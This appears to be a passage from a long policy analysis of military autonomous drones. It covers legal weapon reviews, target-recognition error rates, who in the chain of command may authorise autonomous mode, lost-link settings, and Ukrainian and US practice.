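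The two positions give the same answer for an update that adds an autonomous mode. They differ over a drone whose software changes a little on every mission, because each change may be immaterial on its own. Buchan's approach then works only if someone keeps measuring how the drone behaves and tells the lawyers when it has changed enough to need a new review. A force could avoid much of the problem by preventing the software from learning in the field, so that every change arrived as a separate version that engineers could test.

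### What the reviewer needs to know

Under remote operation, the reviewer can count on the operator for much of the target recognition. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, call this kind of control "direct", and call control "indirect" when people rely on trust in the system's performance. An autonomous mode depends more on indirect control, so the reviewer needs evidence of how well the software performs.

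This evidence has to include how often the software misses a real target and how often it mistakes something else for one. The reviewer also needs to know the weather, terrain, speed and traffic in the tests, and whether anyone tried to deceive the sensors. Buchan describes how an enemy could alter a school bus so that software mistakes it for a military transport vehicle. Good test results may still not be enough, because engineers often can't explain why a neural network reached them, and the software may have learned to recognise the test site rather than the target.

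If the evidence is weak for some conditions, the reviewer can exclude those conditions from the approval. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) describes limits that a reviewer could write into an approval. Some apply to the weapon, such as the types of target it may attack, how long and over what area it may search, and how it shuts down. Others require users to choose surroundings without civilians, to keep civilians out during the operation, or to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene. For the drone on the road, an approval might allow only army trucks as targets, a search of at most 40 minutes and a box of at most six kilometres.

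### A small error rate on a busy road

Even very accurate software can attack mostly the wrong vehicles if real targets are rare. Suppose testers show the drone's software 500 army trucks and 500 civilian vehicles. It recognises 495 army trucks and mistakes 5 civilian vehicles for army trucks. In this test, the software is right 99% of the time, and 99% of the vehicles it would attack are army trucks.

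Now suppose that drones search a public road over many days, during which 2,000 vehicles pass and only 10 of them are army trucks. With the same error rates as in the test, the software picks out about 10 army trucks (99% of 10) and about 20 civilian vehicles (1% of 1,990). If a drone attacks each vehicle that the software picks out, about two in three attacks are on civilian vehicles, because 199 civilian vehicles pass for every army truck.

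If *p* is the share of army trucks in the traffic, the share of correct attacks is:

0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*))

The result falls from 99% in the test, where *p* was 0.5, to 33% on the road, where *p* is 0.005. Cutting the false-match rate from 1% to 0.1% would help a great deal, but about one attack in six would still be wrong.

A reviewer can use the formula to set a condition. Article 36 sets no maximum error rate, but if the reviewer wants at least nine attacks in ten to be correct, *p* must be at least 1/12. The approval could let crews activate the autonomous search only on roads where observers have counted at least one enemy army truck in every 12 vehicles during the past day. On other roads, an operator would have to approve each attack. The captain could check the count at 13:45, before the operator activates the mode.

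The calculation assumes that the software is equally likely to mistake any civilian vehicle for a target. But it may mistake the village cooperative's flour truck for one every time, because the army uses the same model, and never make that mistake with a bicycle. An average over all civilian traffic hides this difference. The reviewer should therefore ask for separate tests on the civilian vehicles that look most like the target, and might forbid the mode wherever civilians drive the same model as the army.

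### Ten days for counter-drone weapons

The ten-day limit in Defense Secretary Hegseth's September memo on defences against drones gives lawyers little time for such questions. According to the Pentagon press release, reprinted by the St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the limit applies only "generally" and runs from the "receipt of necessary information", and the department's offices must share the reviews they complete. An official who denies a request to use a counter-drone system must give the reasons in writing. If an official does not act within 30 days, the requester must tell Hegseth's office.

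The memo covers guns and interceptors with an autonomous mode for shooting down drones, but not a drone that hunts trucks. It does not change the rules on when troops may use these systems. According to ExecutiveGov, equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, will not undergo an extensive legal review.

Hegseth issued a corrected copy of his counter-drone guidance dated November 5. The changes that Vincent (2026) describes in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* mostly concern who handles the reviews. The first version gave a role to a deputy general counsel for the Pentagon's new unmanned-weapons programmes. Under the corrected version, completed reviews go to the general counsel's office through the legal adviser of Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's work against drones. Hegseth also removed a sentence about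 the deputy helping to coordinate a "fielding review". The Pentagon has not explained whether this removes the review itself or only the deputy's part in it. Officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force.

One reason for speed is the danger from unauthorised drones, which have repeatedly flown over American bases. In January, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General called for urgent action to protect the bases in *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026). Sharing reviews also saves work. If one base has already had a jammer reviewed, a second base with the same jammer and similar surroundings gains little by starting again.

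Counter-drone weapons can endanger bystanders. DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026) describes how jamming can disrupt the radar, communications and satellite navigation of passing airliners. Under an agreement that five federal departments announced on November 9, the Federal Aviation Administration will still assess the safety of proposed systems, but quickly, and can restrict airspace if it thinks a risk remains. This assessment protects aircraft but doesn't determine whether a weapon complies with the law of armed conflict.

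The deadline could also bias reviewers towards approval. A lawyer who finds a gap in the test data may need weeks to get an answer from the engineers, and a refusal has to go to the task force with an explanation. The press release mentions no such requirement for approvals. Ten days seems reasonable for another copy of a gun that lawyers have already reviewed for the same use. For the first review of an autonomous mode, it is reasonable only if the "necessary information" includes proper error rates and test conditions. If a manufacturer's summary is enough to start the ten days, the lawyers may run out of time before they find out what is missing.

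### Few known reviews, and fewer public ones

Most states have a duty to review new weapons, but observers know of fewer than 20 that carry out reviews. Buchan takes this figure from The Strategist's 2019 article *Keeping up with conflict* and concludes that many parties to the protocol probably break Article 36. Some states may conduct reviews without disclosing them.

States disclose little even about their procedures. By 2006, only six had given the ICRC the documents that set up their review systems: Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States. France and the United Kingdom told the ICRC that they carried out reviews, but they did not release their instructions. The United Kingdom published an account of its system in 2016, and Australia published a detailed guide in 2024.

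States usually keep their reviews secret. Buchan accepts that national security can justify this, but thinks secrecy lets some states review weapons less thoroughly than others and makes outsiders doubt that reviews happen at all. People living near the captain's road would normally have no way to learn whether a lawyer had examined the drone's autonomous mode or had forbidden its use in traffic like theirs.

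Proposals for more openness mostly concern procedures. Parties to the protocol can already ask one another how they conduct reviews, and a Red Cross conference in 2003 invited states to exchange their experience voluntarily. In 2020, France suggested that states share information about their procedures and jointly define best practices. In 2022, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed good practices for autonomous weapons.

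An earlier Red Cross conference, in 1999, had also encouraged openness about weapons evaluations. States have a reason to resist this, because the published details could help an enemy. For example, if a state published a condition that crews must not use the search mode in heavy rain, civilians and foreign lawyers could better judge the review, but the enemy would also learn when to move its trucks.

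## Who may order the switch during an operation?

No public American or British rule specifies the rank of the officer who must order the switch. Approval for fielding and a favourable legal review make an autonomous mode available. After that, authority to order the switch depends on permissions that commanders pass down the chain of command, mostly in rules of engagement that armed forces keep secret. A captain may therefore have this authority in one brigade but not in another.

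### From the capital to the control screen

In the United States, orders for military operations run from the president through the defence secretary to a combatant commander, then through lower headquarters to the unit that flies the drone. The political leaders set policy and approve the main rules of engagement. They can permit autonomous attacks in some wars but not others, or keep certain decisions for themselves, such as whether to allow an autonomous search near a neutral country's border.

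The combatant commander decides which forces may use autonomous mode, and where, but can permit only uses that the Pentagon has approved. The commander can require every request to come to headquarters or can delegate the decision, for example to brigade commanders, who may delegate it again if their orders allow it.

A tactical commander, such as the captain in the road example, applies the permission to a particular road and hour. Subordinates can normally tighten a superior's limits but not loosen them. If the brigade allows searches of up to 40 minutes, the captain may order a 20-minute search but not a 60-minute one. The captain may also decide not to use the mode.

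The operator may have a button that starts the autonomous search, but needs an order to press it. *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, a Just Security summary of a three-part series in the journal International Law Studies, lists the operator's functions as guiding the weapon, observing it and stopping its attacks. Tiredness, overload and too much trust in the machine can make all three difficult. The article concludes that operators have, in some ways, less control than the designers and commanders who made the earlier choices.

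Orders that don't mention the autonomous mode are dangerous because one captain may assume that any approved weapon can be used in all its modes unless someone has restricted it, while another waits for explicit permission. Rules of engagement can prevent this confusion by stating who may order the switch and whether that officer may delegate the decision.

### What the commander has to decide

Robert Work, the Pentagon's second in command from 2014 to 2017, thought its policy included too little about how a human decision to use an autonomous weapon relates to what the weapon then does. He proposed seven principles in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

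Under these principles, only people may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill someone, and activating an autonomous weapon is such a decision. A responsible chain of command must set the objectives, rules of engagement and limits. Anyone who authorises or operates the weapon must know enough about its expected performance, the intended target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are present. Commanders must act if the weapon seems not to be working as intended, and someone must investigate any unintended attack on noncombatants.

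The most contentious principle makes supervision optional once a person has deliberately decided to carry out a lawful attack. Work's example is an American bomb that releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles. The munitions strike within seconds, so supervising each one would take 40 people. Requiring this might push commanders towards less precise, unguided weapons.

This is convincing for the bomb, because a commander has already chosen the group of vehicles. It is less convincing for the captain's drone, because the captain has chosen only a kind of vehicle. The principles don't settle whether knowing the target profile counts as knowing enough about "the intended target".

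The International Law Studies series gives commanders a longer list of tasks. They decide whether to deploy the weapon, in what area, against which categories of target and for how long. They also train their units, oversee updates and tests, and may need to seek a new legal review if the system has changed substantially. No test can predict everything, especially against an enemy who adapts, so commanders need to know where the weapon tends to fail, though they don't need to be able to write code.

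A US-led political declaration on military AI requires commanders to "exercise appropriate care". *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* interprets this as a conscious decision for the particular context, informed by the system's function, the commander's training, the target and surroundings, and the law of armed conflict. A colonel or a lieutenant could meet that standard. Former CIA director David Petraeus argues that the United States has no military doctrine for autonomous formations, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg.

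### Hold, tight and free

Air-defence crews already work under a standing permission, called a weapons control status, which has three settings. *Machines Under Command*, an opinion article in The American Mind, proposes using the same settings for autonomous weapons. The second column below gives the article's definitions, and the third applies them to the captain's road.

| Status | What a crew may attack | What it would mean for the drone |
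|---|---|---|
| Hold | Targets in self-defence or on a specific order | The operator needs an order for each attack, as under remote operation |
| Tight | Targets positively identified as hostile | The drone may attack vehicles that its software identifies as army trucks |
| Free | Targets not positively identified as friendly | The drone may attack almost anything, including the tractor and the bus |

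A commander sets the weapons control status to suit the mission, the threat and the surroundings, so crews do not have to ask before every shot. The American Mind proposes that military doctrine allow the most permissive settings only where targets are easy to tell apart. It would allow "tight" or "free" for attacks on warships in a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait with little civilian shipping. In central Tehran, where soldiers and civilians share the streets, it would require "hold", with a person authorising each attack.

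The proposal's main attraction is that it makes a specific person responsible for the permission. The article calls a status "a decision with a name and an owner", and says the commander who sets it answers for the consequences. It argues that the public already trusts commanders to set the status for human crews, and so can trust them to set it for machines.

For the captain, the switch would usually mean moving from hold to tight. Software would then decide whether a target was "positively identified" as hostile, and it might identify the flour truck that way. Investigators would know who had accepted that risk, but this would not make the truck any safer. The statuses do not prevent every mistake with human crews either, as the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 showed.

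A weapons control status also doesn't limit how far a drone may fly, how long it may search or how many attacks it may make. The self-defence exception under weapons hold needs explaining too, since a commander may not want a drone to kill people merely to protect itself. The status could therefore be one line of a switch order but could not replace the order.

### Deciding before the battle

A commander can change a weapons control status in seconds, which leaves little time for thought. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that commanders set out before deployment, in an "advance control directive", what a weapon may do when events move too fast or too slowly for people to follow. The directive is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

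Commanders would prepare by working with the weapon during development, training, exercises and trials. A simulation can slow down a very fast weapon's actions so that people can examine each decision, or speed up a sea patrol that lasts for weeks with little happening. For a swarm, commanders would study the results of many simulated missions with different risks. They would choose which future actions to authorise with expert advice and without the pressure of a battle.

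Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, treats the result as an explicit contract that lawyers could compare with the weapon's behaviour after an incident. Devitt leaves the legal form and specific limits for others to work out, and accepts that a contract may not fully explain new and unexpected behaviour.

The medical comparison is limited because a commander's directive puts at risk people who never agreed to it, whereas patients accept risks to their own bodies. If a patient's directive does not cover what happens, a doctor can consider what the patient would have wanted, but nobody can make that kind of judgement for a drone that has lost contact.

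Still, the idea suggests a useful division of work. A brigade could write a directive weeks ahead for one type of drone on one type of terrain, and the captain would choose only a road and an hour within its limits. The directive could also list events that end autonomous mode. Devitt describes the Ocius Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance vessel that crosses the ocean autonomously but switches to remote operation when a person needs to help it avoid a collision.

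### Britain: out of the loop "when required"

Al Carns, then Britain's armed forces minister, reopened the British debate in late May 2026, when he was interviewed after a drone industry summit in Latvia for the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. He said there must be a human in the loop, but that forces must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required", because adversaries won't care about having one. He added that some British missiles could already fly forward, identify targets and strike them.

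Carns did not say who would decide when this was "required". He insisted his view was consistent with government policy, though the Financial Times reported that some officials wanted human involvement to become optional. EFE's *Reino Unido estudia usar armas autónomas que pueden disparar sin intervención humana* (May 30) said it was unclear whether his words marked a change of policy.

He may have been right about the policy. The 2022 British document requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. According to Vesti.bg, this can include control through setting the system's operating parameters. Britain told the UN in 2024 that it had no fully autonomous weapons, which it defined as weapons without such involvement or outside human responsibility, and that it did not intend to develop any. If the captain's choice of profile, road and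 time counts as involvement, the drone could choose a truck by itself without being "fully autonomous" by that definition.

David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, defended this kind of control in a Guardian interview that Vesti.bg reported. In 2014 he chaired a University of Birmingham commission that doubted whether autonomous weapons could comply with the law of armed conflict. He now thinks war is becoming too fast for people to authorise each attack, so they will inevitably supervise weapons instead. Before a mission, a person would weight six variables and set values such as the expected proportion of civilians near the target.

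Chris Cole, director of the campaign group Drone Wars UK, called the idea ridiculous and dangerous. Cole argues that AI only processes data and cannot judge whether a loss of life is proportionate to the military advantage. Omand would answer that a person makes the moral judgement when setting the values. But the captain's estimate of how many civilians are near the road could be wrong by the time a truck arrives, and the drone would still use that estimate when applying an otherwise sensible rule.

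By August, Andy Burnham had become Britain's prime minister. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) describes his new government as increasing its commitment to military AI, with partnerships with Ukraine and the United States. The official wording on human involvement has not changed. In UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*, defence minister Luke Pollard repeats the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" and says people must remain responsible for decisions to use force. In February, the previous government began a review of the rules on uncrewed and autonomous systems, which would be an obvious place to settle who may order the switch.

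### The United States: speed and confidence

AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports contrasting public remarks by two senior US officials. In January, Defense Secretary Hegseth told SpaceX employees that he would reject AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars", and that he wanted systems without "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". In May, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa that troops had to be "very careful" about using AI to deliver lethal force.

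The two positions are compatible. Bradley can imagine AI determining which targets to hit, provided that people are confident it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". Hegseth was talking about restrictions that suppliers place on their software, and he too limits himself to lawful uses. The positions would differ in practice when a weapon is lawful but commanders do not yet trust it. Under Bradley's test, such a weapon would stay under remote operation. Hegseth did not address that case.

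A supplier may also be part of the chain of authorisation, as in Hegseth's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic was concerned about unchecked government use of its technology, including in fully autonomous armed drones, while Hegseth insists that the Pentagon may use AI in any lawful way. According to AP, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and ended its $200 million contract, and the company sued. If a supplier can forbid a use by contract or block it in the software, a commander with every military permission for the switch may still be unable to make it.

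The US targeting doctrine revised in April is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the revised doctrine describes current practice as one in which "a human initiates actions" and future systems as ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In current practice, a commander orders the switch. In the future systems, software might start the search itself, so a commander would have to give permission earlier, or no commander would have authorised the search.

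These passages are in a chapter on the future and do not authorise anyone to make the switch now. The doctrine also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision followed a comprehensive process over several years, so it probably wasn't a quick response to Hegseth's demands.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could complicate the chain of command further. It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*), and each armed service would set up its own component of it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). If the new command supplies drones for a war that a regional commander is running, both commanders might claim the right to set the conditions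 for the switch. The regional commander has the better claim, because he or she is responsible for the other troops in the area and is more likely to know where civilians are.

### The colonel or the captain?

Senior officers can see things that a captain cannot, such as the patrols of neighbouring units and the diplomatic cost of a mistake. On May 7, 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility struck one in Latvia, a NATO member. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military had discussed another theory, that the drones locked on to the wrong facility by themselves, possibly after jamming confused them. Under either explanation, the strike created a problem between governments. It is also easier to apply the same standard everywhere if only senior officers can order the switch.

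Requiring a colonel's permission causes delay, and the colonel often knows the road less well than the captain does. If 40 crews a day ask a colonel for permission and each request takes five minutes, the colonel spends more than three hours on them. A busy colonel may start approving requests without reading them properly. Jamming that threatens the drone's link may also cut the captain off from the colonel.

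A unit under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, so it needs advance permission to switch to autonomous mode. *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology*, a Cipher Brief column by Joey Gagnard, argues more broadly for delegating control to machines because they can keep up pressure on an enemy when human operators would tire, and because one person can manage many of them. Gagnard stresses that the commander remains responsible for the mission.

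Soldiers under fire will naturally give great weight to their own survival and may know little about who else is nearby. They may also leave the autonomous mode on after the danger has passed. If the permission to switch is vague, a unit allowed to use the mode for defence may start using it to hunt targets.

The need for speed justifies delegating the decision to switch for a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, but not for the captain's search, which begins 15 minutes after planning starts. Political leaders could therefore let units switch their defensive guns to automatic fire, but require a brigade commander with a legal adviser to order the switch for searches of public roads. Anyone in the chain of command should be able to stop either.

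The hardest case is a platoon under artillery fire whose drone can find the guns only by searching autonomously, because the enemy is jamming its link. The platoon's commander would have to weigh the risk to soldiers of waiting against the risk to civilians of letting the drone search. Political leaders should decide beforehand how much risk to civilians is acceptable and write that limit into the rules of engagement, so that a lieutenant doesn't have to set it under fire.

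### A complete switch order

Gagnard's sample order for intense fighting with no civilians present is "Identify and destroy targets in [defined area]". It doesn't specify a time limit, the kind of target, the number of attacks or how to stop them. A captain on a public road, where civilians may be present, needs to specify much more.

Suppose the brigade commander has allowed the captain to order autonomous searches of the road between the bridge and the quarry. The captain now knows about the cooperative's flour truck and has posted an observer by the quarry, where it joins the road. This invented order takes those facts into account:

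| Field | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising commander | The captain, under the brigade commander's written permission of that morning | The operator can check that the captain has the authority |
| Weapon | Loitering drone 3, software version 4.2 | The legal approval covers this version, and another may recognise trucks differently |
| Area | The first two kilometres of road from the bridge | The flour truck joins the road four kilometres outside this area |
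| Start and expiry | 14:00 to 14:20 | The captain's information about traffic and patrols soon goes out of date |
| Permitted target class | Trucks of the approved army model driving from the bridge towards the quarry | The flour truck sets out in the opposite direction |
| Maximum number of attacks | One | The captain can examine the result before risking the same mistake again |
| Forbidden objects | Any vehicle within 100 metres of the bus stop, and any truck with a person or another vehicle within 50 metres | Tests have shown that the software can apply these rules, whereas it cannot recognise a civilian driver |
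| Who may revoke it | The operator, the captain or the brigade commander, each acting alone | Stopping an attack should need less agreement than starting one |
| What ends it automatically | One attack, the expiry time, leaving the area, an unreliable position reading, or 30 seconds without a link | The permission ends even if nobody can reach the drone |

The limits on area and time reflect an old worry about unintended attacks. The LOCAAS, an American drone-like weapon that Work describes, could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they feared such attacks, especially over larger areas and longer searches.

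A limit of one attack is easy to enforce here because the drone has one warhead. If the order covered four drones and allowed two attacks, each drone would have to signal the others when it attacked. Jamming could block those signals, and all four could attack. The captain could avoid this by activating only two drones.

The entries also work together. If the observer sees the flour truck turn onto the road at 14:09 and it drives at 40 kilometres an hour, it will reach the search area at 14:15, so the operator has six minutes to end the search. If the link fails at 14:10, the search ends automatically 30 seconds later. The direction rule gives some further protection, but only on the outward journey, because the truck will look just like an army truck when it comes home over the bridge.

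These precautions mean that an enemy can save the ammunition truck by jamming the link for half a minute. The captain could remove the 30-second limit and let the drone keep searching, but neither the observer's warning nor an order to stop would reach it during the jamming.

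## What happens when a drone loses its link to the operator?

When a drone loses its link, it follows a setting that somebody chose before take-off or a manufacturer's default that nobody changed. In the captain's order for the road, the setting ended an autonomous search after 30 seconds without a link. A different setting can make the drone start searching for targets by itself if the link fails while an operator is flying it by hand. The drone then switches to autonomous mode without anyone ordering the switch at that moment.

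### Five settings

Suppose the operator is flying the captain's drone by hand at 14:10 when an enemy jammer cuts the link. What the drone does next depends on its setting:

| Setting | What the drone does after 14:10 | Is this autonomous mode? |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies back to its launch point with the warhead unused | No |
| Loiter | Circles and waits for the link to come back | No, as long as it attacks nothing |
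| Self-destruct | Blows itself up or dives into empty ground | No, because it selects no target |
| Continue to a chosen target | Finishes the attack on a truck that the operator had already marked | No, this is semi-autonomous |
| Search for a new target | Attacks a vehicle that matches the stored target profile | Yes |

A crew can combine these settings, for example by having the drone loiter for a minute and then return. Loitering always needs a second setting, because the battery will run out. Returning is risky if the enemy is also jamming satellite navigation, because the drone may not find its way. A drone that does get back also brings a live warhead to its crew.

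Self-destruction wastes the drone and drops debris on whatever is below, but it reliably ends the attack. The Latvian company Origin Robotics chose self-destruction for the Blaze, an interceptor drone it supplies to Ukraine. A person confirms each attack, and the Blaze destroys itself if the link breaks, according to the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, which summarises interviews by Business Insider.

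A drone may also plan its own route around a jammer but still rely on a person to choose its target. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that in January Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling more than 200 drones. A researcher said that an algorithm let the drones plan their own flight paths under jamming.

### Target lock in Ukraine

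The setting that matters most in Ukraine is the one that keeps the drone flying to a chosen target. The operator sees a vehicle through the drone's camera and marks it on the screen. The software then tracks the vehicle from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it. If jamming cuts the video or the control signal, the drone keeps heading for the vehicle.

Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses battlefield lessons for Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, told Business Insider that many Ukrainian drones have this function. Operators often lose the signal shortly before impact, and the enemy isn't always the cause. The Hornet, a medium-range strike drone, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal and can lose its connection when it dives steeply to attack.

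Interceptors use a similar function. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) describes one that shot down a Russian attack drone after the operator selected the target with a single click. The Ukrainian defence ministry says the system automates 95% of the interception, but the operator still chooses the target, so the interceptor is semi-autonomous. Russian manufacturers have started fitting jammers to their attack drones, so an interceptor's link to its operator is likely to fail just as it closes in.

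Target lock is fairly easy to build. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* lists it among the narrow, predictable tasks that machine learning can often perform without much computing power. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells the TFL-1, a module that adds target lock to other makers' drones. The company says the module starts at $150 and makes a drone two to five times as likely to hit its target.

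A drone that searches for its own target after losing the link can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that uses target lock. Target-lock software compares each new picture with one particular truck, for example, while search software compares everything on the road with a description of a truck. The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July was built to search and had no radio link to an operator.

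Target lock becomes hard to separate from autonomous target selection when the software loses its target. Suppose the marked truck drives under a bridge and two similar trucks come out. The software could abandon the attack, try to identify the marked truck, or target the nearer one. If it targets the nearer one, it has chosen a target that no person selected, even if the manufacturer still calls the function target lock.

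Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web of June 2025 is also hard to classify. Ukrainian forces smuggled drones close to Russian air bases in trucks, and Ukraine says they hit 41 aircraft. Some drones lost their signal, and Ukraine says they then used AI to continue along a planned route, with warheads that activated automatically when the drones detected their targets. Those drones were semi-autonomous if the planners had picked out particular parked aircraft, but they were selecting their own targets if the software accepted any bomber of the right type. Even in the second case, the aircraft on one airfield might count under the Pentagon's definitions as a single group that the planners had selected, which would make the drones semi-autonomous.

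### How well does it work?

In 2024, a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most units flying small first-person-view drones hit their targets 30% to 50% of the time, mainly because of jamming, and that new pilots' hit rates could be as low as 10%. The official predicted a hit rate of about 80% with AI guidance (Hunder, *Ukraine rolls out dozens of AI systems*).

In September 2026, the defence ministry said that hits with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year and that its forces were using more than 70 systems based on AI and computer vision (Censor.NET, *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*). The ministry gave no starting number, so the increase could be from 100 hits to 1,000 or from 10,000 to 100,000. It also gave no number of misses, so nobody can calculate a hit rate or check the 80% prediction from these figures.

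In a more informative test that month, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and Brave1, a state-backed defence technology cluster, compared seven manufacturers' systems. The ministry describes the test in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A manufacturer passed if its drones hit the vehicle in at least two of three attempts. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their systems for purchase.

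Three attempts are very few. If a drone's chance of hitting is *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing is:

3*p*² − 2*p*³

A drone that hits half the time therefore has a 50% chance of passing, and one that hits 80% of the time has a 90% chance. The group's result is stronger evidence than any single pass, because if all seven systems hit only half the time, there would be about a 1 in 16 chance of six or more passing.

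The test measured whether a drone could reach a vehicle, and the ministry mentions no jammer, decoy or civilian traffic. The ministry says the drones struck in "fully autonomous mode", which seems to mean that nobody was steering them. By American definitions, the attack was semi-autonomous if the pilot marked the vehicle first, and autonomous if the software found and chose it. With only one obvious target on the range, the result might look the same in both cases.

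### The test near Bakhmut

Ukraine has apparently tested drones in combat that choose their own targets, including people. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the drone company Aero Center, described the test at a press event held by the Ukrainian embassy. The news site Glavcom retells his account, citing New Scientist, in *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*.

A Ukrainian unit sent ten quadcopters towards a set part of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then changed to a "Terminator" mode, in which they were to destroy everything their software recognised as a target. The operators had no video and could not intervene. The crew had arranged the switch before launch, so jamming did not cause it, but from then on the drones were in the same position as drones that start searching for targets when a jammer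 cuts their link.

Afterwards, crews flew piloted drones over the area and found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. Small Wars Journal reports that two Russian soldiers were killed, and *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports two or more. No video of the attack exists. The inspection is fairly good evidence that the drones killed people, although other weapons were also killing people on that front. The inspection can't show what the software recognised, or whether any of the soldiers were wounded or trying to surrender when the drones attacked.

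Kokhanovskyy's account is also second-hand, since his company was not present at the test, according to *Без оператора і без зв’язку* (Shpodareva, 2026). He has a commercial interest too, because he wants Ukraine to relax its rules and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors. The date of the test is unclear. He put it about two years before the reports of June 2026, but Glavcom places it during Ukraine's counteroffensive, which fits 2023 better.

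Nobody has publicly said who authorised the test. Shpodareva reports that a Ukrainian unit carried it out but does not name the unit or its commander, and the other reports do not name an authorising officer. It is therefore unclear whether the defence ministry approved the test, knew of it beforehand or learned of it afterwards.

The reports call it a one-time test because the military did not then use the mode widely, which Kokhanovskyy attributed to a ministry ban on full autonomy in the last stage of an attack. Speakers at the same event said that government policy requires a person to identify and confirm the target. If the ban was already in force during the test, the unit either had an exemption or broke the ban. If the ban came later, it doesn't explain who allowed the test.

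The reports also differ on what the ban covers. Glavcom describes it as applying to the final stage of attacks in general, while *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*, in Tom's Hardware, describes a ban on autonomous targeting of humans. The narrower ban would allow the Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor that can destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. It might also allow a drone that attacks trucks, unless the ministry considers that to be targeting the people inside.

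Officials were discussing a looser rule with defence companies in 2026. Major Danylo Polozhukho, whose drone regiment did not take part in the test, told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator involved and does not use drones that select and attack targets on their own. Anthony King, who studies war at the University of Exeter, argues that human control is still more effective as well as more ethical.

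### Who authorised a switch that nobody ordered?

Suppose that at 13:50 the captain tells the operator to set the drone to search for army trucks if the link fails for 30 seconds. The drone takes off, an enemy jammer cuts the link at 14:10, and the search begins 30 seconds later. The captain gave the drone permission to attack in the 13:50 order, and the enemy later met the order's condition by jamming the link. Nobody touched the control screen at 14:10, and the enemy soldier who turned on the jammer can't have given that permission.

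The captain therefore has to make the same judgement about trucks, traffic and patrols as for an ordinary switch, assuming that the link will fail. This can be harder, because the link may fail anywhere on the flight. If the drone is allowed to start searching wherever that happens, the captain needs to know who is driving on every road along its route. It would be safer to allow the search only inside the box and have the drone self-destruct or return if the link fails outside it.

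With target lock, somebody enables the function and an operator then marks a particular truck, often only seconds before the link drops. With a search setting, the only human decision is to enable it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that once jamming has cut a drone off, only what people put into it before launch matters for liability. Those inputs can still show a lot about the captain's decision, such as how loosely the captain described the trucks and how large an area the drone could search.

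Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster, says soldiers themselves will decide whether to use AI guidance in each mission, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026). It doesn't specify whether a brigade commander or the pilot would decide.

It is harder to say who gave permission if the manufacturer turned the search setting on by default and a tired crew never opened the menu. The Cipher Brief warns that "Architecture becomes policy", meaning that technical design can settle how far people take part in decisions. A commander can prevent this by stating the link-loss setting in every flight order, including orders for drones the crew intends to fly by hand, and by having the operator check the setting before launch.

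### The American rule on lost links

In 2012, the US Department of Defense's original Directive 3000.09 set an explicit rule for semi-autonomous weapons carried on or built into uncrewed platforms. Engineers had to design them so that, if communications weakened or failed, they would not select and attack a target that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone that lost its link could therefore stay locked on a selected target but could not search for a new one. A drone designed to search after losing its link could still enter service, but only as an autonomous weapon, which usually required senior approval.

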